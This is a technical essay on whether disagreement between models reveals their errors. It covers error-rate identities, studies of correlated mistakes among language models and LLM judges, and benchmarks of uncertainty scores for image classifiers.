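If a question has exactly one right answer and two models answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong, as the line and the parabola illustrate. This is true regardless of how the models work or how they were trained. It doesn't apply to questions with many right answers, such as a request to name a French painter.

To turn the rule into a statement about error rates, count 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. When two models disagree on a question, their counts add up to at least 1. When they agree, the counts add up to at least 0. Averaging over all the questions gives

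$$e_1+e_2\;\ge\;D,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the models' error rates and $D$ is the share of questions on which they disagree. If two models disagree on 30% of questions, their average error rate is at least 15%. With more than two models, at most one group of models that give the same answer can be right. If ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give three different dates for a battle, at least two of them are wrong.

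Disagreement sets no upper limit on error. Let $s$ be the share of questions on which both models give the same wrong answer, and $t$ the share on which they give different wrong answers. A question that only one model gets wrong adds equally to $e_1+e_2$ and to $D$. A question in $t$ adds twice to the error rates and once to $D$, and a question in $s$ adds twice to the error rates and nothing to $D$. So

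$$e_1+e_2=D+2s+t.$$

Two models that never disagree could both be right every time or both be wrong every time.

Krogh and Vedelsby's identity gives a similar result for numerical predictions. Suppose $M$ models predict $f_1,\dots,f_M$, their average is $\bar f$ and the true value is $y$. Each model's error is $f_m-y=(f_m-\bar f)+(\bar f-y)$. Square this and average it over the models. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from the average add up to zero, which leaves

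$$\underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{ensemble error}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m (f_m-y)^2}_{\text{average member error}}-\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m (f_m-\bar f)^2}_{\text{spread}}.$$

The ensemble error can't be negative, so the average member error is at least as large as the spread. In Draper's oil example, the ten forecasts averaged about \$39, and their 90% range implies a standard deviation of about \$7.30, which squares to a spread of about 53. The actual price was \$13, so the ensemble's squared error was 676 and the average member's was about 729. Disagreement therefore accounted for only about 7% of the average member's error. If the price had been \$39, the spread would still have been 53 but would have accounted for all of the average member's error.

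The limit applies to the average member and not to the ensemble, whose error can be zero however much its members disagree.

### Two models that are each 80% accurate

How well disagreement warns of error depends on how often the models make the same mistake. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. In the first case below, they err independently and never give the same wrong answer. In the second case, when the first model is wrong, the second model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time.

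| | No shared wrong answers | 60% of the first model's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Only the first wrong | 16% | 8% |
| Only the second wrong | 16% | 8% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 4% | 0% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 0% | 12% |
| Chance that the first is wrong if they disagree | 56% | 50% |
| Chance that the first is wrong if they agree | 0% | 14% |

In the first case, the models disagree on 36 of every 100 questions, and the first model is wrong on 20 of those 36. Whenever the models agree in this case, both are right. In the second case, they disagree on 16 of every 100 questions, and the first model is wrong on 8 of those 16. They agree on the other 84, but both are wrong on 12 of them.

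In both cases, the first model is wrong in about half of the disagreements, so a user who checked only those would hardly notice the difference. But in the second case, 60% of the first model's errors are among the answers the user didn't check.

We can also express this as an AUROC. Let $r$ be the share of the first model's errors that the second repeats, and let $u$ be the second model's error rate on questions that the first gets right. Disagreement flags a wrong answer with probability $1-r$ and a right one with probability $u$. Counting ties as half,

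$$\text{AUROC}=(1-r)(1-u)+\tfrac12\big[(1-r)u+r(1-u)\big]=1-\frac{r+u}{2}.$$

This gives 0.90 in the first case ($r=0$, $u=0.2$) and 0.65 in the second ($r=0.6$, $u=0.1$). Comparing the first model with an exact copy of itself ($r=1$, $u=0$) detects errors no better than guessing. Neither does comparing it with a model that is always wrong but never gives the same wrong answer ($r=0$, $u=1$). A good second model has to be accurate when the first model is right and make different mistakes when the first model is wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues try to meet both conditions by comparing models of similar ability from different vendors. The MIT claim depends on $r$ and $u$ among the answers that the first model gives confidently, which may differ from the overall values.

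### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

The inequality allows two networks that each have an error rate of $e$ to disagree at any rate from 0 to $2e$. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained pairs of networks on separate datasets and found that their disagreement rate on new inputs was nearly equal to $e$.

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that this nearly holds even when both networks learn from the same data, though one might expect sharing data to make them agree much more. The table gives their averages for 18-layer ResNets trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

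| What differed between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

A developer could therefore estimate a network's error rate without labelling any new images, by training it a second time and counting disagreements.

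Jiang and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average if the ensemble of all networks that the training procedure could produce is calibrated. Here an ensemble's confidence in a class is the share of its networks that choose that class. In a group of pictures that 90% of the networks label "cat" and 10% label "dog", two networks chosen at random disagree about a picture with probability $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18$. If the ensemble is calibrated, 90% of these pictures are cats. A random network is wrong about 10% of the cats and 90% of the dogs, so its error rate is also $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18$. If a share $q$ of the networks chooses "cat" and the rest choose "dog", both rates are $2q(1-q)$, and averaging over all the groups gives the result.

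Calibration is a strong assumption here. When every network predicts "cat", the ensemble's confidence is 1, so calibration requires the picture to show a cat. The theorem therefore assumes that the networks never all make the same error, the kind of error that disagreement can't reveal.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, tested this assumption. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on its test images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. Calibration got worse as disagreement increased on both sets, and was worse overall on CINIC-10. The assumption therefore fails most where a developer would most want an estimate of the error. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels, which a developer could use to measure the error directly, a circularity that Jiang and colleagues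 acknowledge.

The criticism applies more to the explanation than to the observation. In the same experiment, error still rose almost linearly with disagreement. Jiang and colleagues also found that error and disagreement were approximately equal on some new kinds of image. They trained networks on photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches and tested them on the other kinds. With networks pretrained on ImageNet, the equality clearly failed for only three combinations, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches.

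Kirsch and Gal also point out that this disagreement rate measures total uncertainty, not epistemic uncertainty. If one network gives a blurred digit a 0.51 probability of being a 3 rather than an 8, and another gives it 0.49, they choose different labels even though their mutual information is almost zero. The theorem also applies to a single calibrated network that samples its answers from its softmax probabilities, so it is not in itself a reason to prefer several models to repeated sampling from one.

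### Average error and the error on one input

As with calibration, an accurate estimate of how many answers are wrong doesn't necessarily show which ones are. If 90% of the networks label each picture in a group "cat", two random networks disagree on any given picture with probability 0.18, but a random network is wrong with probability 0.1 if the picture shows a cat and 0.9 if it shows a dog. Disagreement can distinguish this group from one that 99% of the networks label "cat", but it can't identify the dogs within the group.

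Real networks behave similarly. Jiang and colleagues cite Nakkiran and Bansal's evidence that disagreement is higher than error on many inputs and lower on many others, but that the differences roughly cancel across the dataset.

The equality implies that disagreement misses many errors. Suppose two networks sort 1,000 pictures into two classes, each gets 100 wrong, and they disagree on 100. With only two classes, two wrong answers on the same picture must match, so $t=0$ and the accounting equation gives $200=100+2\times50$. Both networks are therefore wrong on the same 50 pictures, and disagreement misses half of each network's errors even though the disagreement rate equals the error rate of 10%.

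With more than two classes, the disagreement rate gives only a range for the share of errors that go undetected. For the CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their starting weights, the equation means one network could repeat between about 9% and 54% of the other's errors.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models from different vendors differ in more than their random seeds, so they might share fewer mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the other, run by Hugging Face, had 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

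On the first leaderboard, HELM, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Almost every pair exceeded the random rate. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

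The 60% on HELM is a share of the questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the same quantity as the 60% in the two-model example. To get $r$ from the HELM figure, one would have to multiply it by the chance that the second model is wrong when the first is.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to see which pairs of models agreed most on their errors. Coming from the same company raised the rate of identical errors by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture raised it by 8 points on Hugging Face, and models of similar size also had more errors in common. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate was about 14 points higher on HELM and 5 on Hugging Face.

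When leading models make the same mistakes, checking one against another is less likely to reveal an error. Shared mistakes also affect evaluations in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated less accurate models, because they marked wrong answers as right when they would have made the same mistakes.

### Whether difficult questions explain the shared errors

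Comparing models' agreement with random choice among the wrong options can overstate their similarity, because even unrelated models would often choose the same wrong option if it were much more plausible than the others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the data from both leaderboards with a statistical model that accounts for this. It gives each model an ability and each answer option its own difficulty, and treats only the remaining correlation as excess. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

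However, the difficulty estimates come from the same models' answers. If all the models share a misconception about a question, the statistical model treats that question as difficult. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, these didn't appear correlated, but the correlation emerged as they added models from other companies. They conclude that they can't tell whether HELM's models err independently after accounting for difficulty, or are so alike that the method can't detect their similarity.

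Disagreement between models doesn't reveal mistakes they all share, whatever the cause, but the cause affects what to do about them. A model from a different vendor might avoid a misconception that comes from one company's training data, but it probably won't help with a question whose wording misleads almost every model.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three much newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs from the RewardBench test. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Their average error correlation was 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models fail on exactly the same pairs.

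Error correlation again differed little by vendor. Across six leading models, it averaged 0.42 between models from different vendors and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Adjusting for difficulty didn't reduce the correlation on RewardBench either, though Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how five small open-weight models performed. A question can be easy for small models and still mislead large ones, so this result doesn't settle the issue Jo and colleagues raise.

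Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the labels. If a pair has the wrong label, three good judges will all appear to make the same error. When judges are wrong on only 8% of pairs, a few bad labels can account for a large share of the apparent errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the correlation, but they report this check for their ten open-weight judges, which were wrong far more often.

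### Choosing a second model

Hossain and colleagues found that leading models and small open-weight models rarely share errors, with an average correlation of 0.07. The table uses their average accuracies and correlations to compare two ways of checking a leading model, with a small model or with another leading model, for a judge that is right 92% of the time. The last four columns are rough calculations from those averages.

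| Second judge | Its accuracy | Error correlation | Share of first judge's errors repeated | Chance that the first is wrong if they disagree | Chance that the first is wrong if they agree | AUROC of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 92% | 0.56 | 60% | 50% | 5% | 0.68 |
| Small open-weight model | 66% | 0.07 | 45% | 13% | 6% | 0.61 |

Low error correlation isn't enough to make a second model useful as a check. The small model repeats fewer of the leading judge's errors, but it is wrong so often that about seven in eight of its disagreements with the judge are false alarms. The other leading model is the better check here, even though its errors are much more correlated with the judge's.

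The table also gives a realistic example of the second case above, since the other leading model repeats 60% of the first one's errors. But disagreement is less likely to reveal an error when judges choose between only two responses, because two judges that are both wrong must give the same answer. On a question with many possible wrong answers, a small model might repeat far fewer of the leading model's mistakes.

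### When every model is wrong

Adding models helps reveal a shared mistake only if at least one of them doesn't make it. Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often this happens. Suppose each of three models is wrong on half of the questions, and any two of them err independently. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted the questions that every model gets wrong. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. On multiple-choice science questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test, 52 models never all failed on the same question. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, all the models failed on the same 10, compared with none when the options were left in. These counts are small.

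Disagreement between models may work just as well on open questions as on multiple-choice ones, even though removing the options seems to make it more common for every model to be wrong. With four options and dozens of models, some model will often pick the right one by luck. Without options, the models can all be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement still gives a warning. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. On these questions, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong option ranged from about 23%, roughly what random choice would produce, to 100%. Disagreement would have exposed many but not all of these errors.

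*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes six questions on which four models agreed unanimously and were marked wrong. Two were grading mistakes, where the models had given the right answer in a different format. In the other four, the models shared a convention or assumption. For example, all four gave a reaction's energy as 1,900 kJ per mole, while the reference answer gave it per gram. Arithmetic errors would probably have produced different answers, but here the models interpreted the question the same way.

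### Shared errors in numerical estimates

When models give numerical answers, the correlation between their errors determines how much of the error appears as disagreement. If the errors have equal variance and each pair has correlation $\rho$, the expected variance of the answers across a large ensemble is $1-\rho$ times the error variance. The remaining share, $\rho$, comes from error common to all the models, so it doesn't appear as disagreement.

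*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how errors correlate when 15 small models answer Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that few people know. The correlation was 0.91 between errors in two answers from the same model and 0.59 between errors in answers from different models. The spread among repeated answers from one model would therefore reflect about 9% of the error variance, and the spread among answers from different models would reflect about 41%.

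This supports using several models rather than one, though most of the error remains hidden either way. Averaging is limited for the same reason. The variance of an average of $n$ answers with error correlation $\rho$ equals that of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. Thirty answers from different models are worth only about 1.65 independent ones, and thirty from the same model about 1.1.

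### Shared errors among confident answers

Most of these measurements cover all errors, whereas the MIT claim is about confident errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, answered the same GPQA question 50 times. At least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of the runs, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement runs.

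In an exploratory check with three Claude models, Ding found that the two smaller ones chose the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than expected by chance. Some confident errors therefore recur across vendors, but this result doesn't show whether a second model would catch most confident errors or only a few.

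## Tests on image classifiers

Image classifiers are convenient for testing whether disagreement between networks reveals confident errors, because researchers know the right labels and can train many networks with little compute. Error detection tests whether an uncertainty score is higher for images the classifier gets wrong, while out-of-distribution detection tests whether it is higher for images unlike the training data. Only error detection tests the MIT claim directly, but much of the evidence for epistemic uncertainty, including the experiments with ambiguous digits and clothing, comes from out-of-distribution detection.

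In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) set up both tests and used the highest softmax probability as the score in each. The table gives some of their results. NotMNIST contains letters in various typefaces, and SUN contains photographs of scenes.

| Trained on | Test error | AUROC for errors | Average confidence in wrong answers | Unfamiliar images | AUROC for unfamiliar images | Average confidence on unfamiliar images |
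|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% | notMNIST | 0.85 | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% | SUN | 0.95 | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% | SUN | 0.91 | 56% |

The MNIST network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 86%, which would mislead anyone who took the number literally. Its confidence still separated errors from right answers very well, because it was usually higher for right answers. But the network was more confident about letters than about the digits it misread, so its confidence was a worse guide to unfamiliar images than to errors. For the other two networks, confidence was a better guide to unfamiliar images.

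An AUROC of 0.97 also makes the score seem more useful than it would be in practice. Only 1.7% of the digits were errors, so flagging even a small share of the correct ones produces many false alarms relative to the number of errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged answers that are wrong, averaged over cut-offs. For MNIST errors it was 0.48, so about half of the flagged digits were false alarms. Confident errors are also rare, so the same problem arises with any score used to detect them.

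Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested deep ensembles by training networks on MNIST digits and then showing them notMNIST letters. They expected a good method to be less certain about classes it had never seen. The ensembles were more uncertain on unfamiliar inputs, and across the experiments they matched or outperformed Monte Carlo dropout. This was an early success for ensembles, but it did not isolate the effect of disagreement between members, because the researchers averaged the members' probabilities and measured the confidence of the average. That confidence can be low because the members disagree or because each of them is unsure.

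### Why detecting unfamiliar images isn't detecting errors

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 familiar images, of which it gets 100 wrong, and 1,000 images of things it has no class for. An uncertainty score gives every familiar image 0.1 and every unfamiliar one 0.9. Its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images is 1, but its AUROC for detecting errors on familiar images is 0.5, because all the familiar images tie. If a researcher pools both sets and counts every unfamiliar image as an error, the AUROC is 0.95, even though the score can't separate wrong answers from right ones on familiar images.

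Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object to the label "out-of-distribution". They imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears. If it is given an ape of a breed missing from its training data and labels it "ape", there is no reason to reject the answer, because it is right. People can disagree about whether the picture is an outlier, but usually not about whether the answer is right. The classifier cannot label a meerkat correctly, because its only options are "ape" and "bear". The usual out-of-distribution test also rewards a confidence score for treating familiar images as safe, including those the classifier gets wrong.

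Real scores show the same split. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for the features' normal spread, so it is closely related to feature density. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with softmax confidence in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Test | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, Mahalanobis score |
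|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images against CIFAR-100 images | 0.972 | 0.982 |
| Errors on CIFAR-10 images | 0.949 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-100 images against CIFAR-10 images | 0.919 | 0.943 |
| Errors on CIFAR-100 images | 0.903 | 0.830 |
| Familiar house-number digits against unseen ones | 0.938 | 0.973 |
| Errors on familiar house-number digits | 0.902 | 0.864 |

The Mahalanobis score did better than softmax confidence in all three comparisons on unfamiliar classes, but worse in all three on errors. The gap on errors was widest when Jaeger and colleagues trained the transformer on broad categories from CIFAR-100 and tested it on kinds of object they had left out of those categories. Softmax confidence ranked the errors with an AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.576 for the Mahalanobis score.

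### A comparison across kinds of failure

Jaeger and colleagues wanted a single contest between methods from research communities that had rarely tested against each other. They used six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, wildlife photographs from camera traps (iWildCam), tissue slides (CAMELYON) and ImageNet photographs in 13 broad categories (BREEDS). The test images fell into four groups:

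- Ordinary test images came from the same source as the training data.
- Corrupted images had one of 15 types of damage, each at five levels of intensity.
- Sub-class shifts kept the classes but changed what was in them, for example with unseen breeds or slides from another hospital.
- New-class shifts showed things outside all the training classes, such as unseen species or pictures from another dataset.

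Jaeger and colleagues trained convolutional networks of modest size and fine-tuned a vision transformer that others had pretrained on ImageNet. The scores they compared included softmax confidence, entropy, the largest logit, the Mahalanobis score and three methods that learn a separate confidence score during training. For Monte Carlo dropout, they ran each image through the network 50 times and computed several scores from the outputs, including mutual information. Mutual information was the only measure of disagreement in the comparison, and they didn't test deep ensembles.

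Their main measure was AURC, because some methods change the classifier as well as the score. ConfidNet, for example, is a learned method that trains a second network to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. On CIFAR-100 it ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.889, against 0.875 for averaged dropout confidence. But the classifier with dropout was right 75.5% of the time, and ConfidNet's classifier 73.3%. Dropout had the lower AURC, 0.067 against 0.073, so a user would have accepted fewer wrong answers with dropout, despite its slightly worse ranking.

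According to Jaeger and colleagues, no method from the literature beat softmax confidence across the full range of realistic failures. For both types of network, either softmax confidence or its average over dropout runs was the best or nearly the best score on ordinary, corrupted and sub-class images. But the largest logit and the Mahalanobis score often did better on images from new classes. ConfidNet did badly on wildlife photographs, with an AURC of 0.143 against 0.062 for softmax confidence.

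On ordinary tissue slides, ConfidNet detected errors with an AUROC of 0.956, clearly above the 0.906 of averaged dropout confidence. A developer working on one task could therefore still gain from a specialised score. The study's negative result is about methods that work across all tasks.

### Disagreement between dropout runs

The most useful comparison for the MIT claim pits averaged confidence against mutual information from the same 50 dropout runs. Both scores apply to the same predictions, so accuracy can't explain any difference between them. These are the AUROCs for the convolutional networks.

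| Test | Highest averaged probability | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on wildlife photographs | 0.902 | 0.897 |
| Errors on wildlife photographs from other cameras | 0.914 | 0.894 |
| Errors on slides from another hospital | 0.700 | 0.668 |
| Errors on CIFAR-100 | 0.875 | 0.841 |
| Errors on corrupted CIFAR-100 images | 0.821 | 0.792 |
| Unseen wildlife species | 0.856 | 0.769 |
| House numbers, after training on CIFAR-10 | 0.943 | 0.904 |
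| House numbers, after training on CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.886 |
| Tiny ImageNet, after training on CIFAR-100 | 0.848 | 0.878 |

Jaeger and colleagues ran twelve tests without new classes on each type of network. Mutual information had a worse AURC than averaged confidence in all twelve tests of the convolutional networks. In the vision transformer, the two scores ranked errors almost equally well, with AUROCs less than 0.01 apart.

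As expected, mutual information does worse at detecting errors overall, since it leaves out errors caused by ambiguous images. The result for unseen species is more surprising, because epistemic uncertainty should be better at detecting unfamiliar classes. The average entropy of the individual runs, which is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty, detected unseen species with an AUROC of 0.868, compared with 0.769 for mutual information. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that they couldn't distinguish the two types of uncertainty by how the scores performed.

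Dropout is a weak test of disagreement, however, because all its copies come from one trained network. These results are strong evidence against using dropout's mutual information to find errors, but only weak evidence against comparing separately trained models.

Averaging 50 runs of the convolutional networks did improve the AURC, which fell from 0.062 to 0.053 on wildlife photographs and from 0.093 to 0.081 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On the corrupted images, nearly all of the gain came from accuracy, which rose from 72.8% to 75.0% while the AUROC for errors hardly changed. The vision transformer sometimes did worse with dropout. On slides from another hospital, its accuracy was 60.5% with dropout and 83.4% without it. Jaeger and colleagues had trained the two versions with different settings, so dropout may not be the whole reason.

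### Medical images

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six datasets of medical images, which showed colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal organs, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinas. All of the test images were of the same kind as the training images, since most of what a deployed system receives should be familiar.

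Bernhardt and colleagues trained every network with dropout and left it on at test time only for the dropout scores. Monte Carlo dropout requires a network trained with dropout, but other studies had compared it with softmax confidence from a network trained without it, so the training method could have explained the difference between the scores. They also judged the scores by AUROC rather than AURC, because they wanted to measure how well each score ranked predictions separately from how well the network classified images.

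No score consistently beat softmax confidence. Ensembles of three networks classified images more accurately than single networks, raising accuracy from 66.3% to 68.2% on kidney cells, for example, and from 90.2% to 92.1% on abdominal organs. But their confidence wasn't consistently better at identifying the errors that remained. Bernhardt and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the less compute-intensive part of the comparison with two other network architectures.

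Bernhardt and colleagues did not test disagreement between predictions as a guide to error, although their study included ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation. For the ensembles, they averaged the members' probabilities and used the probability of the predicted class as the score. For dropout, they used the confidence or the entropy of the averaged output, and this entropy includes both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information, which measures disagreement, could give a different result on the same networks.

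Softmax confidence was the best available guide to errors, though not a good one. Its AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, but it missed many errors even at a cut-off that sent a fifth of the correct predictions to a doctor for checking. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, for example, an AUROC of 0.8 means that this cut-off misses about 36% of the errors.

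### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran a larger comparison that included deep ensembles. They implemented 19 methods, among them dropout, the Laplace approximation, evidential networks, feature density and the Mahalanobis score. They added each method to a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it on ImageNet with five random seeds. One method was too unstable for ImageNet, so they tested it only on CIFAR-10.

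Their first finding is that the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the entropy split rose and fell together. If the two parts measure different things, an image can be high on one and low on the other. Across the twelve methods that produce both parts, the rank correlation between them was 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet. A correlation of 1 would mean that both parts put the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. The experiments with shrunken pictures and irregular polygons had suggested the same difficulty on a much smaller scale.

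Softmax probably produces some of this correlation by itself. Take a two-class problem where the networks' average probability for a class is $p$, and suppose that the gap between their two logits varies from network to network with a standard deviation $\sigma$. For small $\sigma$, the mutual information in bits is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,p(1-p)}{2\ln 2}.$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, this gives about 0.045 bits when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.002 bits when $p$ is 0.99. The networks' logits differ by the same amount in both cases, but softmax compresses the differences when confidence is high. Entropy is also highest when $p$ is 0.5 and falls as $p$ approaches 1. If the logits vary about equally for all images, the two measures will rank the images the same way. Mutual information ranks images differently from entropy only where the logits differ so much that the networks choose different classes.

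Mucsányi and colleagues also consider whether the images themselves could cause some of the correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty. ImageNet contains few ambiguous pictures, so networks have had less practice with them, and both kinds of uncertainty should be higher on such pictures. To see how much correlation this could explain, they used images that several people had labelled and took the spread of the labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty. Its rank correlation with the epistemic estimates was at most 0.45, so they attribute most of the remaining correlation to the formulas. But 0.45 is likely to be too low an upper limit on what the images could explain, because a handful of human labels is a noisy measure of ambiguity. The best scores from almost all the methods, including scores meant to capture ambiguity, had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.46 with the same human labels.

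Even when two uncertainty measures are highly correlated, the second can still help predict errors. Using deep ensembles, Linander, Balabanov and colleagues (2022) found in *Looking at the Posterior* that accuracy depends on aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty jointly, in a way that neither shows alone. The pattern also varied with the network's architecture and the dataset. A rule such as "reject whatever has high mutual information" would therefore work better for some classifiers than others, and a developer would need labelled images to learn how to combine the two uncertainties.

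### Finding ImageNet errors

On error detection, most methods were within 0.014 AUROC of the plain network with its softmax confidence. The comparison favored the other methods, because when a method produced a range of predictions, Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to fourteen ways of turning that range into one score, including disagreement and the entropy of the average prediction, and reported the best. Since even the best score added at most 0.014 for most methods, disagreement probably adds little across all errors.

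Evidential networks were the exception, with considerably better AUROCs, but they were also less accurate. When Mucsányi and colleagues compared them with other methods at similar accuracy, the advantage disappeared. A less accurate classifier makes more mistakes on easy images, and those extra mistakes may be easy to flag. On a measure that takes accuracy into account, evidential networks did worse than the other methods.

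To test out-of-distribution detection, Mucsányi and colleagues mixed ordinary ImageNet pictures with corrupted ones. The Mahalanobis score did best, but it was the only method fitted on this type and level of corruption, and it no longer led at the next level of severity. The feature density method designed by Mukhoti and colleagues came last, with an AUROC of 0.675, though it had detected new classes well in their own experiments. A blurred photograph of a dog still has many features of a dog, which may be why its density isn't especially low.

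Even on this test, disagreement was often not the best score for an ensemble or a similar method. Among the methods that produce a range of predictions, the shallow ensemble, in which several output layers share one network, performed best. When Mucsányi and colleagues replaced its best score with the epistemic part of the entropy split, its performance dropped to about that of the plain network.

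Softmax confidence and most other scores also ranked errors almost as well on corrupted ImageNet images as on clean ones, even when the worst corruptions pushed accuracy below 25%. On CIFAR-10, the scores got worse as accuracy fell. The ranking of methods also differed between the two datasets. On nine of thirteen tasks, the rank correlation between the methods' order on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet was 0.5 or less. This is a reason for caution about the many results in this field that come from small images, whether they are for or against disagreement. A ResNet-50 is also a small network by current standards.

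### Errors that a network makes confidently

All of these comparisons rank errors across whole test sets, whereas the MIT claim is about predictions in which a single model is confident. A score could be much better on those and still lose overall. Suppose a network makes 10,000 predictions:

| Group | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.95 | 8,910 | 90 |
| Confidence below 0.95 | 600 | 400 |

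About 76% of the pairs of a wrong and a right answer combine an unconfident error with a confident right answer, and softmax confidence orders all of these correctly. Both answers are confident in only 17% of the pairs. Suppose that disagreement raises the AUROC within this confident group from 0.7 to 0.9, a large improvement at finding confident errors. This adds 0.034 to the overall AUROC. But if disagreement also misorders one in twenty of the 76%, because the networks agree on some ambiguous images, the overall AUROC loses 0.038. Disagreement would then have a slightly lower overall AUROC than softmax confidence, despite being better at detecting confident errors.

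The findings of Jaeger et al., Bernhardt et al. and Mucsányi et al. are good evidence that disagreement shouldn't replace confidence as a general guide to error. They don't rule out using disagreement as a second check on confident answers, because none of the three papers bases its main results on a separate comparison of confident predictions.

AURC gets somewhat closer to the claim than AUROC does. An error at position $r$ in a list of $n$ answers, ordered from most to least certain, raises the error rate at every cut-off from $r$ onwards. Its contribution to AURC is

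$$\frac1n\sum_{k=r}^{n}\frac1k\;\approx\;\frac1n\ln\frac nr.$$

When 10,000 answers are ranked from most to least certain, an error in 100th place raises AURC about 6.6 times as much as one in 5,000th place, but lowers AUROC only about twice as much. AURC therefore penalizes confident errors heavily, and dropout's mutual information did worse on it than averaged confidence in all twelve tests on convolutional networks. However, each score determines which answers count as confident, so these tests don't compare the two scores on the same set of confident answers.

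Rounding can make softmax confidence look like a worse guide to errors among confident answers than it is. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so they round a probability very close to 1 to exactly 1. Confidences of 0.999999999 and 0.9999999999 then tie. Jaeger and colleagues found that at the usual 32-bit precision, such rounding affected 82% of the vision transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. With no change to the network, the AUROC for errors was 0.693 at 16 bits, 0.859 at 32 bits and 0.949 at 64 bits.

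That difference of 0.09 is larger than most of the reported gains of new methods over softmax confidence. Researchers who find confidence useless among the most confident predictions should therefore first check whether rounding caused the ties. Jaeger and colleagues recommend computing softmax at 64-bit precision or raising the temperature, which keeps the largest probabilities further from 1.

Jaeger and colleagues looked at the three ordinary BREEDS images that a network got "wrong" with the most confidence and found that the labels were ambiguous, so the score had not failed. One shows a bird in front of a computer monitor, and another shows a woman wearing a scarf over a poncho. Three images are weak evidence, but bad labels could distort a test that uses only confident errors, as they could with the RewardBench judges.

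### Whether one larger network would do

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue that a single larger network can match an ensemble's gains in accuracy, uncertainty estimation and robustness. They also found that the diversity of an ensemble's members contributed little to detecting unfamiliar images. In their view, an ensemble's uncertainty estimates are more useful mainly because the ensemble is a better classifier.

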